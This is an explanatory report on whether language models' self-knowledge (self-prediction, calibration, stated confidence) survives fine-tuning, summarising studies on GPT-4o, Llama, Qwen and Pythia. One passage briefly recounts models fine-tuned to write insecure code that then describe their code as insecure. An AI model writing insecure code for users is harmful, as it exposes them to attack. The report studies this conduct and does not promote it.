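# Whether language models' self-knowledge survives continued training

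## What a model can know about itself, and what further training changes

A language model is a computer program that produces text a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment using probabilities it computes from the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A user can ask a model about itself, such as whether it knows a fact, how sure it is of a sum, or whether it tends to flatter people. Researchers can often check whether the reply is true by measuring what the model does. Introspective accuracy is how well a model's statements about itself match what it does, knows or computes, and the term implies nothing about consciousness.

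Most studies test only one version of a model when they measure how accurately it describes itself. But developers keep training many models to add knowledge, fix a fault or suit a customer. If this training changes the model but not its self-description, an accurate description can become false.

### What training does to a model

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most current models have billions of them, and training adjusts them in small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at one moment, and two checkpoints of the same model may behave quite differently. The first and longest phase of training, pretraining, teaches the model to predict the next fragment in a huge collection of text. In this report, "further training" means any training after pretraining.

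In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with the answers they want, and training makes those answers more probable. In preference training, people or another model choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model toward answers like the chosen ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often combine the last two methods by first training a scoring model on human preferences.

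Fine-tuning doesn't have to change all of a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a table of original weights, W, fixed and trains only a small addition, the product of two thin tables B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the thin tables have a width of 64, B and A together hold about 524,000 numbers, some 3% of the nearly 17 million in W. The addition is called an adapter, and removing it restores the earlier model exactly.

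Continual learning is a long series of updates to a model, each starting from the result of the last. A firm might fine-tune a model on medical questions one month and on legal ones the next. Later updates can weaken skills the model learned in earlier ones, and they might weaken its self-knowledge in the same way.

Updates also change things that nobody meant to change. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to answer yes-or-no questions about its own behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning on these one-word answers damaged the model's ability to reason at length before replying. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities largely prevented this. Behavioural drift is the change in a model's measured behaviour between two checkpoints, whether intended or not.

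### Six kinds of self-knowledge

In self-prediction, a model forecasts some property of its own answer without giving the answer. For example, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models what the second character of their response would be if they were given the words "Near the summits of Mount" to complete. A researcher checks the forecast by giving the model only those words. If it continues with "Fuji", the correct forecast is "u".

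A model can be asked how likely its answer is to be correct. It is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer, asked them to judge it, and measured the probability they placed on the word "True". Whether an answer is right is a fact about the world, so judging it well depends on the model's knowledge of the subject as well as on any knowledge of itself.

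To admit ignorance, a model has to judge whether it can answer a question before it tries. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to their models and trained it to estimate the chance of answering correctly. Their largest model gave an estimate of 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when they added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt.

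A model may also describe a habit it acquired in training, even though no training text described that habit. This is called behavioural self-awareness, and a question such as "What is the code you write like?" can test for it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, recount an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then produced sentences such as "The code I write is insecure".

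A model's explanation of what influenced its answer is harder to check, because the researcher must change the supposed influence and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues found that Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two quantities in it were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. A researcher can then ask the model, "If the names were a and b, would your description change?", and the correct answer is yes.

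The last ability concerns activations, the temporary numbers a model computes while processing a text. A researcher can add a pattern to them that is associated with a concept such as bread. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) did this to two large open models, then asked them, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and what the thought was about.

Their results show that even closely related abilities, such as detecting an injected concept and naming it, can differ widely. When the pattern was added at the most favourable depth in the network, the Qwen model reported an injection in 53.9% of usable trials. It named the right concept in at most 13.9%, whatever the depth, and three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Something in the model registered a disturbance, but the model apparently couldn't access its content to report it.

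Training a model in one kind of self-knowledge does not reliably improve the others. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior, then tested them on a broad set of questions about a model's nature and circumstances. The models improved on one task that closely resembled the training but showed no consistent gain elsewhere. They also failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suspect that a self-predicting model internally computes the first step of its answer and derives the property from the result. If so, this method would fail for a long story and would not help a model judge whether an answer is true. A model might describe a trained habit using a different mechanism, such as a stored association between itself and the habit. An update could damage any one of these mechanisms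 and leave the rest intact.

### Does the model know itself, or only its kind?

A language model can describe itself correctly using only what it has read about AI assistants in general. Most assistants are polite, decline to help with bombs and do badly at multiplying long numbers, so a model that has read a lot about them can say all this about itself without using any information specific to it. Such a report doesn't require privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that another model with the same evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger. A person knows they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to rely on outward signs.

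The same work describes a case where models' reports of their own sampling temperature followed the style of the text, though the reports had seemed to show access to the setting itself. Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of words is. A model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the true setting. A different model, given the same prompt and sentence, could infer the temperature just as accurately.

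In the standard test, researchers train a model M1 and a second model M2 on the same facts about M1's behaviour, then ask both how M1 will behave on new prompts. If M1 does better, the shared facts alone cannot explain its success. Binder and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted properties of its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, reached 31.8% when predicting Llama. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off near 35%, so the gap remained.

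On other questions, some studies find this advantage and others don't. Binder and colleagues found none when models predicted whether a user's hint or challenge would change an answer. Llama scored 74.5% predicting itself, and GPT-4o scored 76.5% predicting Llama. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did find one on a similar task. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to state whether and how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint. Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B after the same training. Karvonen and colleagues then tested nearly the same pair of models on a much wider range of behaviours, with 23,944 training examples for each model, and neither model predicted itself better than the other did. They suggest that the effect is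 fragile or that a broader task needs more data to show it, but say they are uncertain.

Self-knowledge is hard to detect partly because models resemble one another. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict whether it will answer a question correctly better than another model's activations do. Over all questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so success at predicting one model's answers usually carried over to the other. On questions that only one of the two got right, the model's own activations predicted slightly better for facts, but not for mathematics. These predictions used the models' internal activations, and a model may fail to put the same information into words.

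Even a clear win for M1 would not settle what kind of process produced it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires the model to represent its own states as such, not just use them, since every computation in a model uses its states. Among surveys of the field, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats privileged access as a hypothesis with negative results against it.

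A model can describe itself correctly from general knowledge of AI assistants as long as it remains a typical assistant, and *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) presents evidence that models' self-descriptions are largely generic. Further training that made the model atypical would not update that general knowledge, so self-descriptions based on it could become wrong. Self-descriptions based on the model's current internal workings would be more likely to change with them.

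### An early negative result

Song and colleagues looked for privileged access in a case where a model's knowledge can be measured directly. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence. For two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, log P(S1) − log P(S2) shows which one the model favours and by how much. The researchers compared this measure with the model's replies to questions such as whether a sentence is acceptable English. They tested 21 open models, from 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, without any further training, on 1,048 sentence pairs. They based the main analysis on the 294 pairs that did not draw near-unanimous answers.

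The researchers' main worry was that a model's replies might fit its own probabilities best just because a model is most like itself, even if it had no special access to them. They checked how well each model's replies fitted the probabilities of every other model, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. If a model had privileged access, its replies would fit its own probabilities better than such a twin's, by more than similarity alone would explain.

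The models' replies showed no advantage in matching their own probabilities. The models did well on grammar by either measure, but the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model, and a model's replies matched its twin's probabilities about as well as its own. After accounting for similarity between models, they matched themselves slightly less well than the general trend predicted. A second experiment, in which models judged which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result. It used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

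Song and colleagues object that Binder's group did not control for similarity in this way. The objection is fair, because Llama and GPT-4o are not very similar. But the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Binder's group also found that, before special training, models predicted their own behavior only about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Song and colleagues tested only self-report without such training, on one narrow kind of knowledge, and they acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

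### Three things an update can do to a self-report

Suppose a model describes itself accurately, and further training then changes its behaviour. Its self-report may change to match the new behaviour, go stale by fitting the earlier checkpoint better than the current one, or stop matching either version.

To tell these apart, a researcher needs two scores, which Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) call Self and Orig in *Introspective Coupling*. Both are calculated from the same reports, which the model gives after the update. Self is the percentage of reports that match the model's current behaviour, and Orig is the percentage that match its behaviour before the training in question. Calculating Self therefore requires re-elicitation, which means measuring the model's behaviour again after the update.

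Take 100 yes-or-no questions of the form "Would you do this?", and let the old and new behaviour differ on 20 of them.

| Reports after the update | Matches on the 80 unchanged questions | Matches with new behaviour on the 20 changed ones | Self | Orig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the new behaviour | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Stale | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Right where nothing changed, coin flips elsewhere | 80 | about 10 | about 90 | about 90 |
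| Coin flips throughout | about 40 | about 10 | about 50 | about 50 |

The stale reports in the second row get a Self score of 80, which looks respectable, even though they miss every change that the update made. The third row is even more misleading, because both scores are 90 although the reports contain no information about what changed.

Only the 20 questions on which the two versions disagree provide evidence. On the other 80, a report matches both versions or neither, so those questions add equally to both scores and cancel when Orig is subtracted from Self. The difference is the number of changed questions on which the report matches the new behaviour, minus the number on which it matches the old, divided by 100. A test with many questions may thus depend on very few of them. If the reports matched the new behaviour on 13 of the 20, coin flips would do at least as well about 13% of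 the time. It takes 15 of 20 to bring that chance below 5%.

What a published score measures also depends on which checkpoint supplied the right answers. Li and colleagues took the answers from Qwen3-8B as it was before they trained it to explain itself, so their 83.4% is an Orig score. They acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. Binder and colleagues graded Llama's and GPT-4o's predictions against each model's behaviour after self-prediction training, which gives a Self score. They then deliberately changed GPT-4o's behaviour in an early test of whether its predictions would change to match.

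A high Self score can also occur without self-knowledge. An update might make a model more likely to answer yes to everything, and a report that gives the same answer every time would then score 100. If an outside model predicted the new behaviour equally well, that would show that the score didn't require self-knowledge.

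## GPT-4o trained to predict itself and then changed

In October 2024, Binder and colleagues released an early test of whether a model's self-predictions follow a change in its behaviour. They presented a revised version of the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They taught GPT-4o to predict its own answers, fine-tuned it to answer differently, and asked it to predict its answers again. Its predictions fitted the new behaviour better than the old. But when the researchers used more data to change a model, it lost the ability to predict itself, and they published almost nothing about how or when this happened.

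### How the models learned to predict themselves

The training examples came from each model's own answers. The researchers gave the model an ordinary prompt, such as "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji", and recorded its reply, for example "Togo". They then wrote a hypothetical question about what the second character of the model's response would be if it were given that prompt. For "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". They also wrote questions about whether a number would be odd or even, whether a multiple-choice answer would be one of two given letters, and whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options.

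The model had to answer the hypothetical question immediately, without writing out its reasoning. Otherwise, it could have written "Togo" and read off the second letter. The researchers also collected the real answer and the prediction in separate conversations, so the model could not copy one from the other.

Each model trained on about 30,000 examples from six kinds of prompt, including Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries and school science questions. The researchers then tested it on six other kinds, including lists of animals and sentences from stories. The properties it had to predict stayed the same, so a model trained to predict the second character of a country's name now had to predict the second character of an animal's name. On the new kinds of prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI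 model, rose from 16.3% to 37.3%.

Some of this gain probably came from the models learning to answer hypothetical questions at all. Before training, they refused about half of these questions, and the researchers counted every refusal as a wrong prediction. After training, they answered nearly all of them. The gain also depended heavily on which property the model was predicting. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 49.8% for the second character of its answer, but only from 7.4% to 8.8% for the third word.

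The comparison with a second model largely avoids the problem of refusals, because both models had the same training in answering. GPT-4o and Llama each had a clear advantage in predicting themselves, but GPT-3.5's was only 0.8 percentage points. The questions might have handicapped the second model by addressing it as "you" while asking about a different model. When Binder and colleagues replaced "you" with "another model", GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting GPT-4 rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy.

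Self-prediction training also slightly changed how the models answered ordinary prompts. To account for this, the researchers trained the second model on the first model's behaviour after self-prediction training. *Strangers to Themselves* reports the same side effect in a 2026 repeat of the training on other models.

### Changing GPT-4o's answers

For the behaviour-change test, Binder and colleagues started with the GPT-4o that had already learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned it to give the answers that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to 1,000 ordinary prompts. They needed GPT-4o only to behave differently, not to copy Claude exactly. Random answers would also have changed its behaviour, but another model's answers kept the new behaviour sensible and about as complex as the old. None of the 1,000 examples contained a hypothetical question, so the training didn't show GPT-4o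 what its new predictions should be.

The researchers then ran the changed GPT-4o on prompts from outside the training set and recorded its answers. They kept the prompts on which its behaviour had changed, asked it the hypothetical questions about them, and compared each prediction with both its new and old behaviour. In effect, they calculated Self and Orig scores only on the questions where the two can differ.

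GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers ran the same test on GPT-4 and Llama. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched the new behaviour, then the percentage that matched the old.

| Property predicted | GPT-4o, new / old | GPT-4, new / old | Llama 3.1 70B, new / old |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 43.6 / 22.5 | 47.2 / 7.2 | 47.7 / 12.6 |
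| Second character | 33.8 / 23.7 | 45.5 / 19.6 | 21.4 / 17.8 |
| Third character | 24.9 / 18.3 | 30.9 / 15.6 | 13.7 / 16.8 |
| Whether the choice fits a described attitude, such as wealth-seeking | 76.0 / 24.0 | 92.4 / 7.6 | 61.3 / 38.7 |
| Whether the answer is one of two given letters | 66.4 / 33.6 | 78.0 / 22.0 | 30.4 / 69.6 |
| Published average | 35.4 / 21.7 | 33.6 / 12.2 | 30.4 / 19.5 |

The published averages are lower than the average of the five rows, so they must include harder properties or give the rows unequal weight.

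GPT-4's result is at least as strong as GPT-4o's, since its predictions matched the old behaviour less often. Binder and colleagues call the Llama and GPT-3.5 results weaker. Their published chart for GPT-3.5 cannot show this test, because its numbers repeat the accuracies from before and after self-prediction training. On one yes-or-no property, the two figures add up to more than 150%, which is impossible when the old and new answers are opposites.

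GPT-4o's 35.4% is not directly comparable with its earlier 49.4%, so the difference doesn't measure how much the update reduced the model's accuracy. The lower figure covers only prompts on which fine-tuning changed the behaviour, and the model may already have been close to giving a different answer on those prompts. The researchers published no score for the prompts on which the behaviour stayed the same.

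No prediction could match both versions, and the largest group, about 43% of GPT-4o's predictions on average, matched neither. After the update, GPT-4o's predictions leaned towards its new behaviour but were usually wrong.

The last two properties in the table have only two possible answers, so a prediction that misses the new behaviour automatically matches the old, even if the model has no trace of its old behaviour left. The baseline for these properties is therefore the 50% that random guessing would score. GPT-4o and GPT-4 scored well above this on both. Llama scored above it on attitudes but far below it on the two given letters, where its self-reports were out of date, with 69.6% of its predictions matching the old behaviour.

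Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers less varied, which makes them easier to guess. To control for this, the researchers rebalanced the test prompts so that always guessing the most common answer would be equally accurate for the old and new behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions still matched the new behaviour more often (36.3%) than the old (21.3%).

Binder's group calls this indirect evidence of introspection, arguing that the 1,000 examples alone aren't enough to predict the changed behaviour perfectly. That is plausible, but they didn't train a second model to predict the changed GPT-4o. An outside model given the same Claude answers might also have predicted some of the change.

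### More fine-tuning removed the ability

Binder and colleagues deliberately limited the fine-tuning to 1,000 examples. In appendix A.3.1 of the 2024 version (A.6.1 in the published version), they write that models stopped being able to predict themselves when the fine-tuning used more examples. In early tests, mixing in self-prediction examples reduced this loss of ability, but they left those examples out to keep the experiment simple.

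The main result shows only that self-predictions followed a change in behaviour after an update small enough for the ability to survive. The researchers also saw the ability fail after larger updates, but they published no figures on the failure, such as the number of examples at which it began or the accuracy at different amounts of training, and they don't name the models they tested. A gradual decline would let a developer set a safe limit on the size of an update, while a sudden collapse would make frequent checks more important.

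They also did not describe what a model did once it had lost the ability. It might have gone back to refusing hypothetical questions, as untrained models often did, answered with a whole word when the question asked for one letter, or answered in the right form but guessed. All of these faults would reduce accuracy, but a model that had only forgotten the form of the answer might need much less retraining than one that was guessing.

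The test also involved only a single update. In continual learning, a model might go through ten updates of 1,000 examples each, and the experiment doesn't show whether those would do as much damage as one update of 10,000 examples.

Research on forgetting in general makes the proposed remedy believable. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on a new task and found that continued training on the kind of data used in pretraining greatly reduced forgetting. Text generated by the model itself worked well in place of the original data. They also found that a model needs enough capacity to learn the new task while keeping the old ones. Most of these models were tiny by current standards, with at most 46 million weights, and most experiments added only one new task.

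Self-prediction examples are also easy to generate, because the model supplies the correct answers by responding to ordinary prompts. If a developer mixed in examples made before the update, they would keep the model in practice at answering hypothetical questions, but they would teach it to predict its old behaviour wherever that behaviour had changed. Examples from the updated model would avoid this, though the developer would need to measure the model's behaviour again as it changed.

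Fresh examples would also have spoiled Binder and colleagues' test, which was meant to show whether predictions would follow new behaviour that no self-prediction example had described. The researchers do not say which kind of example they mixed in during their early tests. Other researchers have since trained models to explain their behaviour alongside other training.

### Does the model just answer the question?

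A sceptic can explain these results without assuming that GPT-4o has any special self-knowledge. When asked for the second letter of the country it would name after Laos, Peru and Fiji, the model may simply have learned from training to ignore the words "if you were asked", work out the next country and give its second letter. Models can already solve similar two-step problems, such as naming the currency of the country where Mount Fuji stands without first writing "Japan".

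On this view, the advantage over a second model is unsurprising. Llama and GPT-4o would choose different countries, so each would get its own letter right and the other's wrong. The experiment would show only that a model usually gives the same answer when someone rephrases the question.

Binder and colleagues accept much of this account. The mechanism they suspect, which they call self-simulation, also has the model compute its answer first. They asked about properties of the answer so that the model could not succeed just by repeating its usual answer. They also note that the models predicted themselves poorly before training, and should have done better if they already treated the hypothetical question as merely a rephrasing. The sceptic can reply that the training taught the models to treat the question as a rephrasing.

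The rest of the disagreement is largely about the word "introspection". Binder's group defines it by the source of the information, so a model introspects if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the same training data, can't report. Self-simulation meets this definition because the information comes from the model's own way of answering. It does not meet the stricter definition of Singh and colleagues, which also requires the model to represent its states as its own. Binder's group also concedes that the ability has no practical use at this level, since anyone can find out what a model would do on a short prompt by giving it the prompt.

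Some of the evidence supports the idea that the models predict their answers by simulating themselves. They did much worse at predicting later parts of an answer, which would take longer to simulate. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its answer 61.6% of the time, the second 15.1% and the third 8.6%. But later words may also be harder to guess by any method, so this pattern alone is weak evidence of self-simulation.

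The models' uncertainty gives better evidence. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time, and a well-calibrated model would predict "a" with that frequency. The training examples showed only a model's most likely answer, not these percentages. But when Llama predicted the second character of an animal name, the average gap between its predicted and real percentages fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after training. For GPT-4o trained on the same examples, the gap was still 21.3 points. Llama seems to have drawn on the same range of possible answers that it used when answering normally. It did not improve on every task, and its gap on questions about attitudes rose slightly, from 24.8 points to 25.3.

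### Why predictions can update and still be lost

Self-simulation would explain why GPT-4o's predictions followed its new behaviour without new examples. Suppose A(w, x) is the answer that a model with weights w gives to a prompt x, and p is a property of that answer, such as its second character. A self-simulating model predicts the property using the same computation that produces the answer, so its prediction is p(A(w, x)). If fine-tuning changes the weights from w to v, the same process gives p(A(v, x)), which is the property of the new answer.

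A model could instead memorise facts about its behaviour, such as "I usually choose the long-term option". Those facts would describe the weights w, and they wouldn't automatically update when the weights became v. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4 fit self-simulation better than memorised facts. Llama's outdated predictions about the two given letters fit self-simulation less well, so a single model may use different methods for different properties.

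But self-simulation is also a skill that the model can lose. The model has to recognise a hypothetical question, work out its answer to the prompt inside it, and output only the requested property of that answer. Fine-tuning on Claude's answers gave GPT-4o practice in answering ordinary prompts but not in the other steps. It may even have weakened those steps, because every example trained the model to give its answer straight away. After enough such examples, a model asked for the second letter of an animal might just name the animal.

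Scores on the unchanged prompts would have helped to distinguish a lost skill from outdated knowledge, both after the 1,000-example update and after the larger ones. Only a model that had lost the skill would do badly on those prompts.

A skill that a model seems to have lost may still be partly there. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on sequences that followed an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences made without some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their own output. But when a sequence in the prompt used one of those rules, they could still predict what might follow, and this ability declined only after much longer fine-tuning. If self-prediction behaves the same way, a model might stop predicting itself correctly long before it loses the underlying ability, and a little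 retraining could make its self-predictions accurate again. Nobody has reported testing this on the models that Binder's group changed.

### Learning about new answers without self-prediction training

The researchers trained GPT-4o on about 30,000 self-prediction examples before changing its behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment without self-prediction training. They took 500 questions from a public collection and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to produce randomly generated labels, 50 in all, as the first or second word of its replies. The training data contained only the questions and labels.

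Afterwards, Naphade and colleagues asked the model questions such as "What will my first word likely be?" It named the right label more often than before the fine-tuning. The labels were random, so the model could not have inferred them from general knowledge about AI assistants. Naphade and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to answer questions about its behaviour just by learning the behaviour.

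The result is still limited evidence of self-knowledge. The researchers published it only as a chart, and they limited the model to the 50 labels, so it could not refuse or give an unrelated answer. Predicting a first word is also very close to producing it. The fine-tuning had linked each question to a label, and that link might be enough to make the model produce the label when the question appears inside a longer one. Predicting the second word is a better test because the model has to skip the word it would normally give first. The experiment had no second model for comparison and no later update, so it shows how a self-report might begin to match a new behaviour but not how long the match would last.

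The same researchers also found some ability to self-predict in models without special training. They asked models to predict a particular word near the start of their own replies, and GPT-4o was right 55.8% of the time. Across all their tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). These accuracies can't be compared with those of Binder and colleagues because the questions differed. But if ordinary training can produce self-prediction, further ordinary training might help maintain it, and the loss that Binder's group saw might be specific to a newly learned skill.

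## Confidence that goes wrong over a sequence of fine-tuning tasks

Binder's group changed each model once before testing its self-predictions again. Researchers who study confidence have followed models through six updates in a row and found that a model's probabilities can become unreliable while its accuracy hardly changes. Fine-tuning can upset either these probabilities or the confidence a model states when asked how sure it is, but only the stated confidence is a self-report.

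### Calibration, the Brier score and coverage

A model that gives 80% confidence to each of ten answers is well calibrated if about eight are right. If only five are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Expected calibration error measures this gap across answers with different levels of confidence. To calculate it, researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

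The Brier score compares the confidence in each answer with the outcome:

BS = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of answers, fᵢ is the confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. At 80% confidence, a right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.64. The model above scores 0.16 with eight right answers and 0.34 with five.

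A Brier score can also worsen just because accuracy falls. If a model gives every answer the same confidence f, and a share p of the answers is right, the score equals (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, and the second depends only on accuracy. If such a model is perfectly calibrated, it scores 0.09 when 90% of its answers are right and 0.25 when half are.

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers. A researcher takes questions that the model didn't train on and that have known answers, and records the probability the model gives to each correct answer. The researcher then picks a cut-off that about 90% of those probabilities reach. For a new question, the set contains every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off. Coverage is the share of new questions whose set contains the correct answer.

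Each answer y to a question x gets a score s(x, y) = −log P(y | x), so less probable answers score higher. With n held-out questions and a target coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score of the correct answers. With 1,000 questions and a 90% target, it is the 901st smallest. Coverage on new questions will then be at least 90% on average, provided that they come from the same source as the held-out ones and the same model scores both.

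An update breaks the second condition. Suppose the cut-off is 10% and a model gives "yes" 55%, "no" 30% and "maybe" 15%, so all three answers are in the set. After an update, the model gives them 93%, 5% and 2%, so only "yes" remains. If the correct answer is "no", the model's top answer was wrong both times and its accuracy hasn't changed, but the set no longer contains the correct answer.

### Five models and eight sequences of tasks

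Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, looked for this effect in two Pythia models (410 million and 1.4 billion weights), two Llama-3 models (1 billion and 8 billion) and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each model on eight sequences of tasks, using LoRA and 10,000 training examples per task. Two sequences came from the language benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE. Three moved from general questions to law, medicine or programming. The others used exam questions of increasing difficulty, news on changing topics, and a mixture of several shifts. They set the cut-offs for 90% coverage and averaged the main results over three random seeds.

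In one run, Pythia-1.4B was fine-tuned on six GLUE tasks in sequence, starting with SST-2, which involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. After SST-2 alone, mean coverage over all six tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.67, while mean accuracy stayed within five points of its starting value throughout the sequence. Coverage fell furthest on MNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Coverage there dropped from 0.87 to 0.34, while accuracy changed by two points.

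The stable accuracy shows little, because the model started at 0.30 on MNLI, about what guessing among three labels would give, and so had little skill to lose. It also hadn't trained on MNLI yet, so the fall in coverage wasn't due to forgetting a learned task. The later figures from this run are erratic too. Mean coverage was about 0.65 after the third task but 0.93 after the sixth, although the average over three seeds was down 15 points at the end of the same sequence. Coverage on MNLI ended at 1.00, probably because the old cut-off now let in nearly every label.

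The full set of results is stronger evidence. Across the seven sequences with fixed answer choices, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4 points by the end. Shihab and colleagues left the programming sequence out of these averages because its answers are open-ended.

Coverage loss did not rise steadily with model size. Llama-3 8B lost the most, at 24.6 points, followed by Mistral 7B at 22.1. But the smallest model, Pythia-410M, lost 20.7, more than Pythia-1.4B (17.9) or Llama-3 1B (17.6). Accuracy fell least in Llama-3 8B, by 4.0 points, and most in Pythia-410M, by more than 7.

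The researchers suggest that larger models have sharper output distributions, which put most of the probability on one answer. A small change to the weights could push the other answers across the cut-off without changing which answer comes first. As evidence, they report that in the Pythia-1.4B experiment, the shift in the whole distribution of scores explained 89% of the variation in coverage change, while the change in accuracy explained only 18%.

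That confirms the scores changed, but it's weak evidence about model size. Coverage is the share of correct answers whose scores fall below the threshold, so it can hardly change unless the scores do. The test also covered only one model, and the result for Pythia-410M doesn't fit a simple link with size.

### A fault that a new cut-off can repair

Methods that protect accuracy did little to preserve coverage. On the mixed sequence, Llama-3 8B lost 33.1 points of coverage under ordinary fine-tuning, and it still lost 22.8 to 30.2 points with ten standard methods, such as penalising changes to important weights or mixing in old training examples. Replaying 5% of the old examples protected accuracy best, cutting the accuracy loss from 8.3 points to 1.7.

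Recalculating the cut-off worked much better. The table shows how much coverage the same model lost on the same sequence with different recalibration methods.

| Method after each update | Coverage lost, in points |
|---|---|
| Keep the old cut-offs | 33.1 |
| Use one new cut-off from the latest task | 12.8 |
| Rescale the probabilities separately for each task | 11.4 |
| Use one new cut-off from all tasks together | 5.6 |
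| Set a new cut-off for each task, from 200 stored examples | 1.8 |
| Set a new cut-off for each task, from 1,000 fresh examples | 1.1 |

A shared cut-off can average 90% coverage across tasks while falling below that on one task and above it on another. Separate cut-offs avoid this, but they require keeping labelled examples for every task and knowing which task a new question belongs to. Shihab and colleagues also don't report how large the answer sets became, which matters because a set containing every possible label always has full coverage but is useless to the user.

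The researchers store the cut-off outside the model, so a collapse in coverage means that the model's output probabilities have moved relative to it. They could restore coverage without changing the weights. They never asked the models how sure they were, so the collapse doesn't show that the models misjudged themselves. Expected calibration error, which needs no stored cut-off, rose sharply at times in Pythia-1.4B, especially on MNLI. The probabilities themselves had therefore become less reliable, but this doesn't show how confident the model would have said it was.

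Other measures based on a model's outputs also change after fine-tuning, sometimes for the better. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares 12 such measures in six models on translation, question answering and mathematics. After one round of fine-tuning, the measures became worse at ranking good answers above bad ones in 112 of 216 comparisons and better in 104.

This even split may partly reflect how the researchers counted. Two of the measures, average token probability and average token entropy, track nearly the same thing in opposite directions. Their published changes are nearly equal and opposite in every comparison, such as +0.209 and −0.208. The same shift may therefore have counted once as an improvement and once as damage. The changes were often large in either direction, so a developer would still need to retest a confidence measure after fine-tuning.

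### What a model states after learning new facts

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then gave it TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and asked it to state its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

They were testing FINCH, a form of fine-tuning that takes smaller steps when the model's errors are large. Each step's size is proportional to 1/√L, up to a fixed limit, where L is a running average of the training error. The researchers argue that large errors early in training are especially likely to damage what the model already knows. The table compares FINCH with ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA and STM, a method that ignores the fragments of text that are hardest for the model to predict. The last three columns show changes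 from the original model, in points.

| Method | Accuracy on the new facts | General abilities | TruthfulQA accuracy | Brier score of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | −2.6 | +9.1 |
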